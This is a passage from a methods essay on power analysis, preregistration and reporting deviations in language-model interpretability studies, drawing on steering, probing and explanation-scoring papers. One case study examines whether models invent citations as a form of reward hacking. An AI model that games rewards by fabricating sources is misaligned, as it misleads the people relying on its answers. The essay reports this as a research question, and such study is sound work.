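The simulation needs a standard deviation between constructs and another between items. Published steering results rarely include both, but Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026) report them in *Beyond Steering Vector*. Their method moves a model's activations along a learned path in several small steps, guided by a written description of the concept. They tested it on 100 concepts not used in training, with ten prompts for each. A language model rated every answer on concept presence, instruction following and fluency, and they combined the three ratings into one score between 0 and 2.

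In the main configuration, the average scores of the 100 concepts had a standard deviation of 0.241, and scores for different prompts within a concept had a standard deviation of 0.427. Each concept's average comes from only ten prompts, so the 0.241 includes some prompt noise. If the simulation used 0.241 and then added prompt noise, it would count that noise twice. The noise in each average has a variance of 0.427²/10, or 0.018. Subtracting this from 0.241², or 0.058, leaves 0.040, so the true standard deviation between concepts is about 0.20.

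From the same figures, the reliability of a concept's score with ten prompts is 0.040/0.058, or about 0.69. A team that used this steering measure with a perfect measure of readability would need about 43 constructs for 80 per cent power at a true correlation of 0.50.

These variances come from one method at one setting. For the version that Jin and colleagues trained on 1,862 concepts instead of about 16,000, the same correction gives a standard deviation between concepts of about 0.36. That version probably works for some concepts and fails for others, which spreads the scores. A team that plans to steer by adding a fixed direction should therefore look for variances from that kind of steering.

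Even a sample of 100 concepts leaves some uncertainty about the standard deviation. Jin and colleagues also scored 500 concepts and divided them at random into five groups of 100. The groups' average scores ranged only from 0.994 to 1.023, but their standard deviations ranged from 0.184 to 0.241. If prompt noise was the same in every group, a team that had seen only the least varied group would estimate the true standard deviation between concepts at 0.12 and plan for about 66 constructs. A team that had seen only the most varied group would estimate it at 0.20 and plan for about 43.

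The five groups show that 100 concepts are enough to estimate the average score, but they don't show that 100 are enough to estimate a correlation. If the true correlation with some other measurement were 0.50, about one group in 20 would give an estimate outside the range from 0.34 to 0.63, and estimates from different groups would often differ by 0.10.

### How small pilots mislead

When no published variances apply, the team can run a pilot, but a small pilot estimates them badly. Asjad scored each variable name by its similarity to the original name and measured how much the score fell when the input was scrambled. Across the first five textbook functions, this difference had a standard deviation of 0.080. From that, Asjad projected that 12 functions would be enough to detect an average difference of 0.065 with 80 per cent power. With 12 functions, the study could detect only a difference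 of 0.133 or more, about twice the projected size.

The seven added functions were more variable than the first five. The detectable difference of 0.133 implies a standard deviation of about 0.165 among all 12. The study would have needed about 50 functions to detect a difference of 0.065 with that much variation, but the collection had only 25. With all 25, the study could detect a difference of 0.071, still worse than the projection for 12.

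An estimate this low was unlucky but not extraordinary. If the differences are normally distributed, a standard deviation of 0.080 estimated from five of them has a 95 per cent interval from about 0.05 to 0.23. The team can guard against an underestimate by planning with a higher value from that interval. The upper limit of a one-sided 80 per cent interval would have been about 0.125 here, close to the 0.127 implied by the results for all 25 functions.

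The pilot's effect was misleading too. Decompilers add prefixes to variable names to show each variable's type. In the textbook functions, removing these prefixes seemed to make the recovered names worse, but the difference shrank to zero as the sample grew.

| Textbook functions | Effect of removing type prefixes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.060 | 0.007 to 0.132 |
| 12 | 0.054 (p = 0.021) | 0.007 to 0.103 |
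| 25 | −0.005 (p = 0.65) | −0.052 to 0.039 |

Each sample includes the one before it, so the 13 functions added last must have averaged about −0.06, roughly the opposite of the average for the first 12. The effect came from one of six comparisons, not a primary one, and would not have survived correction for multiple comparisons. Before the extension, Asjad had committed to reporting a changed conclusion as prominently as a confirmed one.

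Some of the variation came from the language model. Asjad ran the analysis of 12 newly written functions twice with identical inputs. The conclusions did not change, but the smallest detectable difference was 44 per cent larger the second time. For the final claim, Asjad used the less favourable figure, even though the full set of functions gave a smaller one.

A steering team could easily make the same mistake with a correlation. Suppose it runs a pilot on six constructs, observes a correlation of 0.80 and plans the main study for that value. The Fisher formula gives a sample size of about ten constructs. If the true correlation is 0.50, a study of that size has a power of about 31 per cent. The pilot is useful for finding faulty prompts, measuring the resources each construct requires and estimating item noise, since every construct contributes hundreds of items to the noise estimate. But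 six constructs provide almost no information about the correlation, so the value of ρ used for planning has to be based on what would matter in practice.

### Power computed from the result

Some researchers calculate power after the study, using the effect they observed, but Card and colleagues advise against this. For a test based on the normal distribution, this power depends only on the p-value. A p-value of 0.05 always gives about 50 per cent power, 0.01 gives 73 per cent and 0.001 gives 91 per cent. A significant result will therefore always appear to come from a study with at least moderate power, even if the study was tiny and greatly exaggerated the effect.

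*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) includes a power simulation for a study of concept names. The paper's automated system names the concepts it finds in training text. To check the names, annotators looked at lists of words typical of 34 concepts and rated several possible names for each on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing where a name came from. The system's names averaged 3.98, compared with 3.50 for names written by people. The researchers then simulated data from the model they had fitted to these ratings and reported power above 99 per cent "for the observed contrast" with about 20 fully rated concepts, and almost 100 per cent at the actual sample size.

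Observed power adds no information to the interval it is calculated from. One analysis estimated the difference at 0.47 points, with an interval from 0.28 to 0.65. The estimate is about five standard errors from zero, which gives an observed power of 99.9 per cent. The main analysis, which treated the ratings as ordered categories, had a wider interval relative to its estimate, and the same approximate calculation gives roughly 80 per cent.

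A more useful calculation sets the effect size without looking at the result. Suppose a quarter of a point is the smallest difference that would matter to someone choosing between the two kinds of name. With the standard error implied by the first interval, the study had about 75 per cent power to detect that difference. This calculation uses the observed precision but not the observed effect, so it could have shown low power even though the result was significant. The finding looks solid, but the power figure gives no extra reason to believe it.

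Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?*, show how to report a power calculation made after data collection. They scored 79 language models on several kinds of imagination and several kinds of hallucination and correlated the scores across models. Because they already had the data, they called their calculation "design sensitivity" rather than achieved power. They simulated 10,000 samples of 79 models, applied the same Spearman test they had used on the real data, and published the random seed. The design had 80 per cent power to detect a correlation of 0.31 in either direction. With a strict correction for the 63 correlations in each of their maps, the correlation needed for the same power rose to 0.45.

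The Fisher formula gives the same two values to two decimal places, so the approximation appears adequate at this sample size. The simulation added little to the formula because it drew the 79 models independently. The real models came from 18 providers, four of which supplied 45 of them. If differences between providers accounted for half of the variance in both scores, for example, the design effect, allowing for the unequal numbers of models per provider, would reduce the effective sample size from 79 to about 27. The smallest correlation detectable with 80 per cent power would then rise from 0.31 to about 0.51.

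Tang and colleagues note that the correlations they selected had a median strength of 0.56, above even the corrected threshold. But they selected these correlations partly because they were significant, so the median is probably too high. They also repeated the analysis with each provider removed in turn, and at least 70 per cent of the selected correlations survived in two of their three scoring versions. Drawing a shared value for each provider in the simulation would have taken only a few more lines of code and given a threshold that readers could apply to models from a provider outside the 18.

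## Writing the preregistration

Once a team knows how many constructs and items it needs, it can write its preregistration. Suppose the team treats its six-construct benchmark as a pilot. For the main study, it will draw 33 constructs from a list of 120 two-way contrasts that excludes the six pilot constructs. With 100 items for each measurement, this gives about 80 per cent power to detect a true correlation of 0.50.

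### A template with sample wording

| Field | Sample wording (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Claim and population | Among two-way contrasts that an English speaker can judge from a short text, those with higher probe accuracy have larger steering effects. The claim covers the model named below and no other. |
| Constructs | Shuffle the attached list of 120 using the first national lottery draw after registration, and take the first 33. Drop a contrast only if two labellers agree on fewer than 90% of its texts. Take the next one on the list instead, and report the failure. |
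| Model | Name, checkpoint hash, numerical precision and software versions. |
| Items | 100 prompts per construct for the probe and another 100 for steering, from the attached templates. |
| Probe | Logistic regression with the attached settings and 400 separate training texts per construct, at the layer with the highest average accuracy in the pilot. |
| Operating point | Scale every direction to length one and set its strength as a fraction of the size of the activations. Try the attached grid of layers and strengths on the six pilot constructs. Choose the point with the largest average effect that keeps 95% of answers fluent, and use it for all 33 constructs. |
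| Primary metric | The share of answers that the judge assigns to the target side, steered minus unsteered. |
| Controls | 19 random directions of the same length, probes trained on shuffled labels, and nuisance edits. Keep constructs that fail a control, and report the failures. |
| Judge | Model version and full prompt attached. Hide from the judge whether an answer was steered. Count refusals as off target. Two people label 300 answers as a check. |
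| Primary test | Spearman correlation across the 33 constructs, with a Fisher interval. |
| Other tests | Three named secondary tests with a Holm correction. Label everything else exploratory. |
| Stopping rule | Finish all constructs and items before calculating the correlation. |
| Decision rule | Support, evidence against, or inconclusive, with the attached limits and power simulation. |
| Already seen | All pilot results, the two other models and 14 prompt templates tried, and published studies of the same question. |

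The team replaces unusable constructs before it trains any probes, so the results can't influence which ones it drops. It also keeps constructs that fail a control. A construct whose steering direction works no better than random directions has a steering effect near zero, and the team needs such constructs to test whether unreadable properties are also hard to steer.

Random directions show how much any push of the same size would change the answers. With only five, a real direction that beats them all has a p-value of 1/6. With 19, the p-value can fall to 1/20, but the team has to generate and judge 19 more sets of answers for each construct. Shuffled labels show what accuracy the probe reaches when there is nothing to learn. Nuisance edits change something that should not matter, such as a name or the punctuation. If they shift the probe's readings, the probe has partly learned something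 other than the construct.

The judge is another language model, so its version and prompt can change every measured steering effect. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, recommends registering both, along with rules for refusals and unusable answers. A team that decides how to count refusals after reading them can usually find a defensible rule that favors its hypothesis.

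The single primary test keeps the full 0.05 threshold. For the three secondary tests, the Holm correction compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/3, the next with 0.05/2 and the largest with 0.05, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

The team chose Spearman's correlation because the sentiment construct had dominated Pearson's correlation in the pilot. Using pilot data to make this choice is legitimate because the main test excludes the pilot constructs. Readers can judge that only if the preregistration describes the pilot in its last field.

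### What an audit of 17 models found

In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) audited four kinds of interpretability result in 17 open models from five developers. Their steering experiment shows how a few routine choices can produce an impressive trend. For each concept, such as Paris, they subtracted the model's average activations on neutral sentences from its average on sentences about the concept. They added the resulting direction to five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using the same layer setting and multiplier for every model. They measured how much more likely the concept's first token became and found that the effect grew with every increase in model size.

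Wu and colleagues don't attribute this trend to earlier researchers, and they cite a study in which steering became less effective in larger models. They wanted to show what a default recipe can produce. The directions had different lengths in different models, so with a fixed multiplier, the added vector ranged from 12 to 27 per cent of the length of the activations, with no clear relation to model size.

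They then made three changes. They set the steering strength as a fraction of the size of the activations. They measured how much steering favoured the concept's words over those of a matched control, such as Tokyo for Paris. And they chose the layer and strength on 18 of their 24 concepts and scored the other six, rotating until they had scored all 24. The effect now rose by 0.31 per doubling of model size, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.11 to 0.73. The average effects in the five models ranged from 6.9 to 17.2 on the same logarithmic scale. Wu and colleagues conclude that there was no detectable trend, but that the interval doesn't rule out a moderate one.

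Even this interval is too narrow for a general claim about model size. It comes from resampling the 24 concepts while keeping the same five models, but an independent replication would need new models. From the smallest model to the largest, the average effects were 9.4, 17.2, 6.9, 13.2 and 13.1. An ordinary regression on these five averages gives almost the same slope, with an interval from about −3.7 to 4.3. Wu and colleagues estimate that ruling out a slope of 0.3 would take three to four times as many concepts or models. But more concepts would hardly narrow the regression interval, because most of the scatter is between models. A team that registers its unit of inference can't choose between two such intervals later.

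It is also unclear which correction mattered most. Wu and colleagues write that correcting any one of the three choices removes the trend. To test this, they tried all four combinations of original or normalized strength with a fixed or selected operating point, and none had a significant slope. But all four used the new metric, so the test doesn't show whether correcting only the strength or only the operating point would have removed the original trend. With the original strength and fixed operating point, the slope was 0.22, and its interval (−0.02 to 0.62) barely included zero.

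Wu and colleagues also report how many concepts passed three checks. A concept passed if steering with its direction favoured the target over its control, steering with the control's direction favoured the control over the target, and steering with random directions favoured neither.

| Share of concepts that passed | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier analysis, fixed operating point | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
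| 24 concepts, operating point selected on held-out concepts | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

The earlier analysis apparently used eight concepts, since an appendix lists eight for the initial work and every rate is a multiple of one eighth. Wu and colleagues blame the erratic rates mainly on the layer. They had steered two thirds of the way through each model, but every model did best at about four fifths. That may be right, but the number of concepts and the selection method changed together. Two passes out of eight give an exact 95 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 65 per cent, so chance alone could explain much of the variation in the first row. The 16 added concepts may also have been easier to steer. Scoring the original eight at the new operating point would help separate these explanations.

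Choosing the operating point on held-out data can still go wrong if the metric is incomplete. In a Llama-3.1-8B demonstration, adding the Paris direction at 0.2 times the size of the activations moved a story to a Parisian street. At 0.35, the model repeated "Parisian" over and over. The grid for the Qwen3 models ran from 0.25 to 4, and Wu and colleagues chose the point with the largest effect on word probabilities. The sample document therefore also requires fluent answers.

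The choice of metric mattered outside steering too. To find neurons specific to one language, Wu and colleagues first ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the model's errors. Disabling the top Chinese neurons hurt Chinese significantly more than English in all 17 models, but disabling the top English neurons hurt English significantly more than Chinese in only five. When they ranked neurons by how active they were, the effect was significant for each language in seven of the nine models they tested. Either ranking is defensible, so a team that tried both could report whichever suited its argument.

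### Decision rules with three outcomes

A prediction of "a positive correlation" doesn't specify which results would count against it. *Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) suggests that anyone reproducing a result in natural language processing (NLP) should state in advance what would count as success or failure, and the margin of error.

If a replication counts as successful whenever the new estimate has the same sign as the old one, it will succeed half the time even when there is no effect, because the new estimate is then as likely to fall above zero as below it.

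*Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) gives a reason to require more of a replication than an effect in the same direction. The paper studied how language models divide a budget of simulated laboratory measurements between new candidates and repeat tests. One change to the wording of a prompt passed the registered test, but its effect shrank to almost nothing on fresh random seeds. A hypothetical replication might find a difference of +0.008, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.036 to 0.052, which is in the same direction as the original finding but gives it almost no support.

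To conclude that an effect is negligible, a team needs to set equivalence bounds in advance. An effect between these bounds would be too small to matter. The team runs two one-sided tests at the 5 per cent level, one to show that the effect is above the lower bound and one to show that it is below the upper bound. Both tests succeed when the 90 per cent interval lies entirely between the bounds. In the illustration, that interval runs from −0.029 to 0.045. The difference would be negligible with bounds of ±0.05, but the result would be inconclusive with bounds of ±0.03, so a team that chose its bounds after seeing the interval could reach either conclusion.

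For the main study, the smallest correlation that matters is 0.50. Measurement noise would make it look like about 0.47, so the team uses 0.47 as its upper bound. It needs no lower bound, because a negative correlation would also count against the claim. The rule then has three outcomes:

- **Support for a positive relationship:** the whole 95 per cent interval is above zero, which requires an observed correlation of about 0.34 or more.
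- **Evidence against a useful relationship:** the whole 90 per cent interval is below 0.47, which requires an observed correlation of about 0.21 or less.
- **Inconclusive:** any other result.

The table gives the chance of each outcome under the Fisher approximation. This approximation is slightly optimistic for rank correlations, so the team should check the values with its simulation.

| True correlation (illustrative) | Support | Evidence against | Inconclusive |
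|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 87% | 10% |
| 0.30 | 35% | 33% | 31% |
| 0.50 | 80% | 5% | 15% |

A true correlation of 0.30 is positive but too weak to matter to this team, and the study would provide little evidence about it. Showing that a correlation lies between −0.30 and 0.30 is even harder. With 33 constructs, the team would have about a 4 per cent chance of showing this even if the true correlation were zero. It would need about 93 constructs for an 80 per cent chance.

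With the original six constructs and a bound of 0.50, the team would count an observed correlation of at least 0.81 as support for the hypothesis and one below −0.38 as evidence against it. If the true correlation were zero, about 73 per cent of such studies would be inconclusive.

### Stopping rules and anytime-valid intervals

Suppose a team tests its result after collecting each fifth of its data and stops as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05. If there is no effect, about 14 per cent of such studies will produce a false positive. The simplest protection is to fix the sample size and calculate the main result only once, as the sample document does.

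But evaluation software often displays running averages, and people look at them. Asiaee therefore recommends anytime-valid intervals, which researchers can update after every observation. With 95 per cent probability, every interval in the sequence contains the true value, so the team can check the results as often as it likes and stop at any point.

The simplest version divides the 5 per cent chance of error among all possible sample sizes. After n scores between 0 and 1, the interval is the average plus or minus

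√[ln(2/δₙ)/(2n)], where δₙ = 6 × 0.05/(π²n²)

The δₙ sum to 0.05 over all n, so the chance that any interval in the sequence misses the true value is at most 5 per cent. After 500 items the interval is ±0.129. The same kind of formula for a sample size fixed in advance gives ±0.061, and the usual margin of error for a probe accuracy of 80 per cent is ±0.035.

Another version uses betting to get narrower intervals. For each candidate value m of the true average, a hypothetical gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against m. After each score B, the gambler's money is multiplied by 1 + λ(B − m), where λ is a stake based only on earlier scores. If m is the true average, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The interval contains every m for which the gambler has not yet reached 20 units. In Asiaee's experiments, this method reduced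 the number of tests needed to certify a claim by a factor of 10 to 30.

A team may also want to sample more of the prompts where steering seems to fail. Asiaee's method allows this if some prompts still come from the original distribution and the team weights each result to correct for the change in sampling. The weighted average then estimates the same quantity as before.

These intervals cover only the inputs and interventions the team declared. One of Asiaee's examples tests a simplified explanation of a network by swapping parts of its internal state between two runs. Raising the chance of a swap from 0.1 to 0.5 makes the test more severe, which changes the claim. For a steering effect on formality, the interval covers new prompts from the same templates at the same operating point, but not untested constructs.

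The team could apply the method to constructs by drawing them two at a time and scoring a pair as 1 if the construct with higher probe accuracy also has the larger steering effect. If the true correlation is 0.50, the average score is about two thirds, but the simple interval would need roughly 280 pairs, or 560 constructs, to exclude the chance average of one half. It is more practical to plan two tests of the correlation, one halfway through and one at the end. Using a p-value threshold of 0.029 for each keeps the overall false-positive rate near 5 per cent.

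### Cheap reruns, public weights and secret pilots

Researchers running a clinical trial have to register it before they assign the first patient to a treatment. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) points out that language research has no such obvious starting point. A model's weights may have been public for months, and anyone can run the full study in private, keep the version that worked and then register it. The time stamp on a plan therefore can't show that the team wrote it before seeing the results.

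Some economists have argued that registering such cheap experiments has little benefit. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes registration more important, because expense limits how many versions of a study with human participants researchers can try. She compares these experiments with reviews of published studies, which are also cheap to reanalyse and which researchers now routinely register.

To show how much room researchers have to search for a result, Vaccaro tested whether language models show anchoring, the tendency of a number mentioned earlier to pull later estimates towards it. She combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and the answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. Results across the 2,430 combinations ranged from reverse anchoring to effects stronger than those typical in people. Some of that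 spread is presumably real, since anchoring may well differ between models and questions. But a researcher could still pick three models that agree and present them as a robustness check.

Vaccaro's main remedy is for teams to disclose how many prompts they tried in the pilot, which models they tested and whether the results shaped their hypotheses. This depends on honesty, although a false statement stays on record and others may later contradict it. Publishing the code helps others repeat the final analysis, but it doesn't reveal the versions the team abandoned.

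A team can also make a secret pilot less useful. In the sample document, a lottery draw after registration determines the constructs, so the team can't try several random seeds and keep a favourable one. The team could still test all 120 contrasts in secret. To guard against this, it could ask another group to write the prompts after registration, or register its prediction for a model that has not been released yet.

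### Three proposals and registered reports

Van Miltenburg and colleagues found only four papers that mentioned preregistration in the main archive of NLP research. They drafted separate lists of questions for several kinds of paper, including engineering experiments, reproductions and new datasets. Many test sets are already public, but van Miltenburg and colleagues still advise researchers to preregister as long as the model's outputs and scores don't yet exist. Their list for engineering experiments, the closest match for a steering benchmark, covers hypotheses, measurements, settings and data. It has no question about how the researchers sampled their tasks or constructs, so a benchmark team would have to add one.

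*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) splits a preregistration into two parts. Before training, researchers register the question, the outcome, the data and the measure of success. After developing the model but before testing it, they register its final settings and any changes to the first part. This suits the steering benchmark, because the team can register its claim, constructs and metric first, choose the operating point on the pilot constructs, and then register the exact layer and strength before it uses the other 33.

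Hofman and colleagues tried their form with six doctoral students, who had to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. Most of the students saw value in the process, and several had to think harder about choices they would otherwise have left open. But when asked what they would do after a disappointing test result, three of the six described steps that involved going back to the test data. Two of them also wanted to keep updating the plan. A 90-minute trial with six students is too small and short to show how well the form works in practice, but the students' answers suggest that a form without training may not be enough.

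Vaccaro's template has the most detail on language models. Researchers record exact model versions, full prompts, settings, retry limits and the judge. They can also register a staged design, with a rule such as switching to harder items if pilot accuracy exceeds 90 per cent. If they plan to test several prompts or models, they list them all and report every result.

In a registered report, reviewers assess the plan before the researchers collect data, and the journal promises to publish the results if the researchers follow the plan. Van Miltenburg and colleagues favour this format because a null result can't lead to rejection. Reviewers can also correct the design, for instance by pointing out that six constructs can't answer a question about a whole class. But someone has to find qualified reviewers for each plan, whereas an ordinary preregistration, as Hofman and colleagues note, needs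 only a third party to provide a time stamp.

### Objections and replies

Søgaard and colleagues present their arguments as a dialogue between two invented philosophers: Zeny, who favours preregistration, and Socart, who doubts it. Some of the objections apply mainly to registered reports, because Søgaard and colleagues assume that reviewers would assess each plan.

Socart's first worry is that much good research starts without a hypothesis. His example is a study of how a multilingual model transfers knowledge between languages, which found patterns its researchers could hardly have predicted. Zeny answers that exploratory work would not need registration. Socart then suggests that if registration becomes a mark of quality, supervisors will discourage their students from exploring. That is a real risk if reviewers treat "exploratory" as a criticism. For a steering benchmark, though, a team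 can easily do both by exploring freely on one set of constructs and registering a test on another.

Socart also argues that negative results are harder to establish than positive ones. One successful setting shows that a technique can help, but showing that it never helps would require testing every setting. This argument applies less to a correlation across a stated class of constructs, because a team can show that the correlation is below a chosen bound with the same kind of interval it would use to support a positive result.

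Writing a decision rule reveals whether a team has a reason to expect a particular result. Billa's account of steering, for example, implies that steering should fail when a direction favours many other tokens over the intended answer. A team could register which constructs will fail for that reason, which would test the theory more severely than predicting a positive correlation. This partly answers some critics, who say that preregistration does nothing for weak theory. A team can still register a precise test of an idea that makes little sense, and van Miltenburg and colleagues acknowledge that much of their field has effects without explanations and that developing theories first might be more useful.

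Preregistration is probably a modest burden for a study of this kind. Van Miltenburg and colleagues report that registration added little work to their own projects, though two students in Hofman and colleagues' trial worried about the time and energy it would take. A benchmark team has to write its prompts, settings and scoring code anyway. The extra work is mainly deciding on exclusions and decision rules early, and the team would have to make those decisions eventually.

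Long plans also go unread. If nobody compares the plan with the paper, registration can make a study look more reliable than it is. Socart predicts that forms will get longer as institutions add requirements. Data Colada, a blog on research methods by Joe Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn, advised in 2017 that a preregistration should state exactly what the researchers will do but remain short and easy to read. The AsPredicted form, a popular template for experiments, has eight questions. A benchmark team can fit the fields that determine the result on one or two pages and attach the prompts and code, so that a reader can check the main claim in a few minutes.

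Some evidence suggests that preregistration changes results. Vaccaro cites studies in which preregistered work reported smaller effects and more null results than other work. However, Hofman and colleagues warn that researchers who choose to register may already be more careful than those who don't, so registration may not be the cause of the difference.

Søgaard and colleagues conclude that NLP should require preregistration only for confirmatory research in areas where a false positive could do serious harm, such as medicine or law. Elsewhere, they argue, mistakes are easy to correct because others can quickly rerun the experiments. That argument is weaker for small construct sets. Anyone who reruns the six-construct benchmark on the same model will get nearly the same correlation, even if it exists only because of which six constructs the team chose. Correcting that mistake requires developing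 new constructs, which takes far more work than rerunning the published code.

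## Keeping to the plan and reporting departures

Few studies run exactly as planned. A prompt template fails, a construct can't be measured, or the scoring code has a bug. A team can fix such problems without spoiling a preregistered test, but readers need to know what the team had seen when it made each change.

Seven studies from 2026 show how researchers have dealt with this. Five are about interpretability, and the other two are about model behavior but use methods that also apply to interpretability. Their papers describe what went wrong, which makes them good examples but not a representative sample. Most are preprints, and none includes an unregistered study for comparison, so they don't show how often preregistration improves a finding about interpretability.

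### Changes that do not depend on the results

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asked whether language models invent references because training rewards answers that look well sourced. Before querying any model, Naboulsi registered the hypotheses, statistical models, exclusion rules and a hash of the 900 questions on the Open Science Framework (OSF), a public registry. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and almost any change to the file changes the code, so readers can check that the questions are still the same.

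Some of the questions asked for well-known works, which had to date from before 2023 so that every model could have been trained on them. But the program that selected legal cases had no date filter, so 45 later opinions ended up in a group of 100 questions. Naboulsi replaced them with older opinions of similar prominence, drawn at random from the same pool, under an amendment procedure already in the registration. The opinions' dates alone justified the change, regardless of how the models had answered. The original file is still available with its own hash, so anyone can compare the two versions.

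Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined a common way of checking explanations of sparse autoencoder units. A language model reads an explanation and a short text with some tokens marked, then judges whether the marked tokens fit. Chen asked whether a scorer could do well without reading the explanation. Across 1,001 test runs stored on the public site Neuronpedia, a rule that answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models. (The site doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the scoring code.)

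To remove this shortcut, Chen cut new stretches of text in which the unit's strongest response could fall anywhere. In the first version, the strongest responses clustered towards the two ends, so Chen discarded it before scoring anything. In a trial run for a later experiment, a setting for reading a model's output failed on 21 of 100 texts, so Chen switched to a wider setting before the full run. The wider setting still failed on 88 of 11,590 texts, which Chen dropped instead of counting as zeros. Chen reported that every unit kept at least nine of its ten texts.

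A steering team can judge its own changes by asking whether it would make them without knowing if they raise or lower the correlation. Replacing a template because the model can't parse it passes this test. Replacing one because its construct has a disappointing steering effect does not. For each change, the team should:

1. Write down the old wording, the new wording and the reason.
2. List every result that anyone on the team has already seen, including pilots and partial runs.
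3. Save the new version with a date, and keep the old one.
4. Only then run or rerun the affected part.

Enlarging a pilot needs the same care. Chen compared Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers, with an older GPT-4 scorer on 40 neurons and found no clear difference (p = 0.27). Before extending the comparison to 400 neurons, Chen fixed the test and the wording of three possible conclusions. Jev did significantly better on the larger set. Because that set included the original 40 neurons, Chen also reported the result without them, and Jev scored higher on 232 of the remaining 360.

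### When a check fails

Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, asked whether language models represent numbers, durations and distances on a compressed scale, where the step from 10 to 20 is as large as the step from 100 to 200. The OSF plan fixed seven hypotheses, their thresholds and the test materials. One part of the study tested behaviour by asking Llama and Mistral which of two quantities was larger, for example "three dozen" or "twenty-eight".

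With the registered prompts, accuracy was 50 per cent, and the answers depended on the position of the options. Cacioli added explicit A and B labels and each model's normal chat format but kept the same quantities. Accuracy on the main number task was then 78.5 per cent for Llama and 74.8 per cent for Mistral. Cacioli lists the change as a deviation and reports the 50 per cent result as a finding about prompts.

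This was a sensible repair, since you can't tell which comparisons are harder for a model that is guessing. But Cacioli doesn't say how many formats were tried. A second check also failed. In the plan, Cacioli predicted near-perfect accuracy on plain digits, such as 47 against 83, but Mistral scored 50.0 per cent even with the new format. Cacioli attributes this mainly to the model but concedes that the prompt could have contributed. In another part of the study, both models scored at least 97 per cent on digit comparisons, so the prompt may well have been at fault. The cause matters because the registered behavioural claim required both models to pass, and only Llama did.

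A failed check can also make a result impossible to interpret. Shalev Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, studied whether models compute intermediate values that they never write, such as a + b on the way to a + b − c. As a sanity check, the first preregistered probe had to read a digit that appeared in the question. It succeeded 40.8 per cent of the time, exactly the rate from always guessing the most common digit. Because the probe couldn't find a copied digit, its results couldn't show whether the model had computed one, so Shalev Merin recorded the main result as "unscorable" instead of negative.

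The check failed even though the digit was present. When Shalev Merin compared prompts that differed in only one token, a probe read the digit with an average accuracy of at least 0.79 in each of four models, where chance was 0.10. The rest of the paper started from the failed check.

Shalev Merin had designed a test of whether a model's activations follow the operation in the problem, reflecting the sum in addition problems and the difference in subtraction problems. The test later failed a positive control, a case in which a working test must give a positive result. It missed the computed value even one token before the model wrote it down. Shalev Merin didn't lower the threshold. Exploratory work traced the fault to the use of probe accuracy, which was close to 100 per cent for almost any combination of the two numbers. Shalev Merin then designed a new statistic, set its threshold using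 420 simulated datasets with no computed value, and froze both before trying them on new problems.

The new test passed two fresh controls. Shalev Merin disclosed that one of them used a replacement model, chosen after the original had answered only 78 per cent of problems correctly when the plan required 80. In later simulations, the new test gave one false positive in 270 datasets. A minimum signal size would have excluded it, but the plan did not set one, so Shalev Merin reported the test as not specific.

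Frozen code can contain mistakes too. In one of Shalev Merin's studies, the code required 90 per cent accuracy, a threshold copied from an earlier study, although the plan specified 50. In another, the code left out a planned check. Shalev Merin corrected both errors and recorded the corrections. Before registering its plan, a team can catch many such errors by running its code on simulated data, including data that should fail each check.

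If a correction changes the results, readers need both versions. Naboulsi compared a request for citations with a request for an equally long answer, to see whether length alone explained the invented references. The difference was 28.4 percentage points with the corrected pipeline and 12.6 with the registered one. The direction is the same in both, but the correction more than doubles the size of the effect.

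Repeating a study won't necessarily reveal a faulty pipeline. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (Xu and Chen, 2026) studies what improves when researchers search for a better harness, meaning the prompts, token limits and answer-reading code around a model. An earlier search had found a gain that replicated on fresh data. An audit then showed that the program had been sending the model the reference answer with each question. The replication did not reveal this because it used the same program.

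Xu and Chen later inserted defects on purpose, and replication reproduced the resulting distortion in 9 of the 20 cases they could evaluate. A steering team should therefore read the exact text its program sends to the model and compare its results with a trivial baseline before starting the registered run.

### Unused fallbacks and lost constructs

Under Cacioli's plan, the main analyses of time and distance were to switch to a single unit if the model represented "120 seconds" and "2 minutes" too differently. A check triggered this fallback, but Cacioli didn't run the single-unit analyses because both models were already at chance in those domains.

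That reason is weak, because the models performed at chance when units were mixed, and the fallback would have removed the mixed units. Computing time was hardly an obstacle either, since the whole experiment takes under 30 minutes per model on one graphics card. Cacioli acknowledges that the omission weakens the claim that models represent times and distances well but can't compare them.

It also affected the hypothesis that sensitivity differs between numbers, times and distances. Cacioli reported this hypothesis as non-evaluable because two of the three domains gave no usable estimate. That is more accurate than calling it a failed prediction, although the fallback might have made it testable. Of the seven hypotheses, one was supported, five were not and one could not be evaluated.

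In *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, Jiang and Zhang (2026) evaluated only two of their four preregistered tasks. They studied Mamba, a family of language models that carry a running summary of the text forward instead of looking back at every earlier token. They asked whether the units that respond most strongly to certain tokens, such as the one that marks the start of a text, are also the units the model relies on at those tokens. Their preregistered design had 12,096 combinations of model, intervention, units, layers, task and random seed. They evaluated 6,048, because the preregistration let them postpone the code for the other two tasks. They report both numbers, so readers can see that the results don't cover all four tasks.

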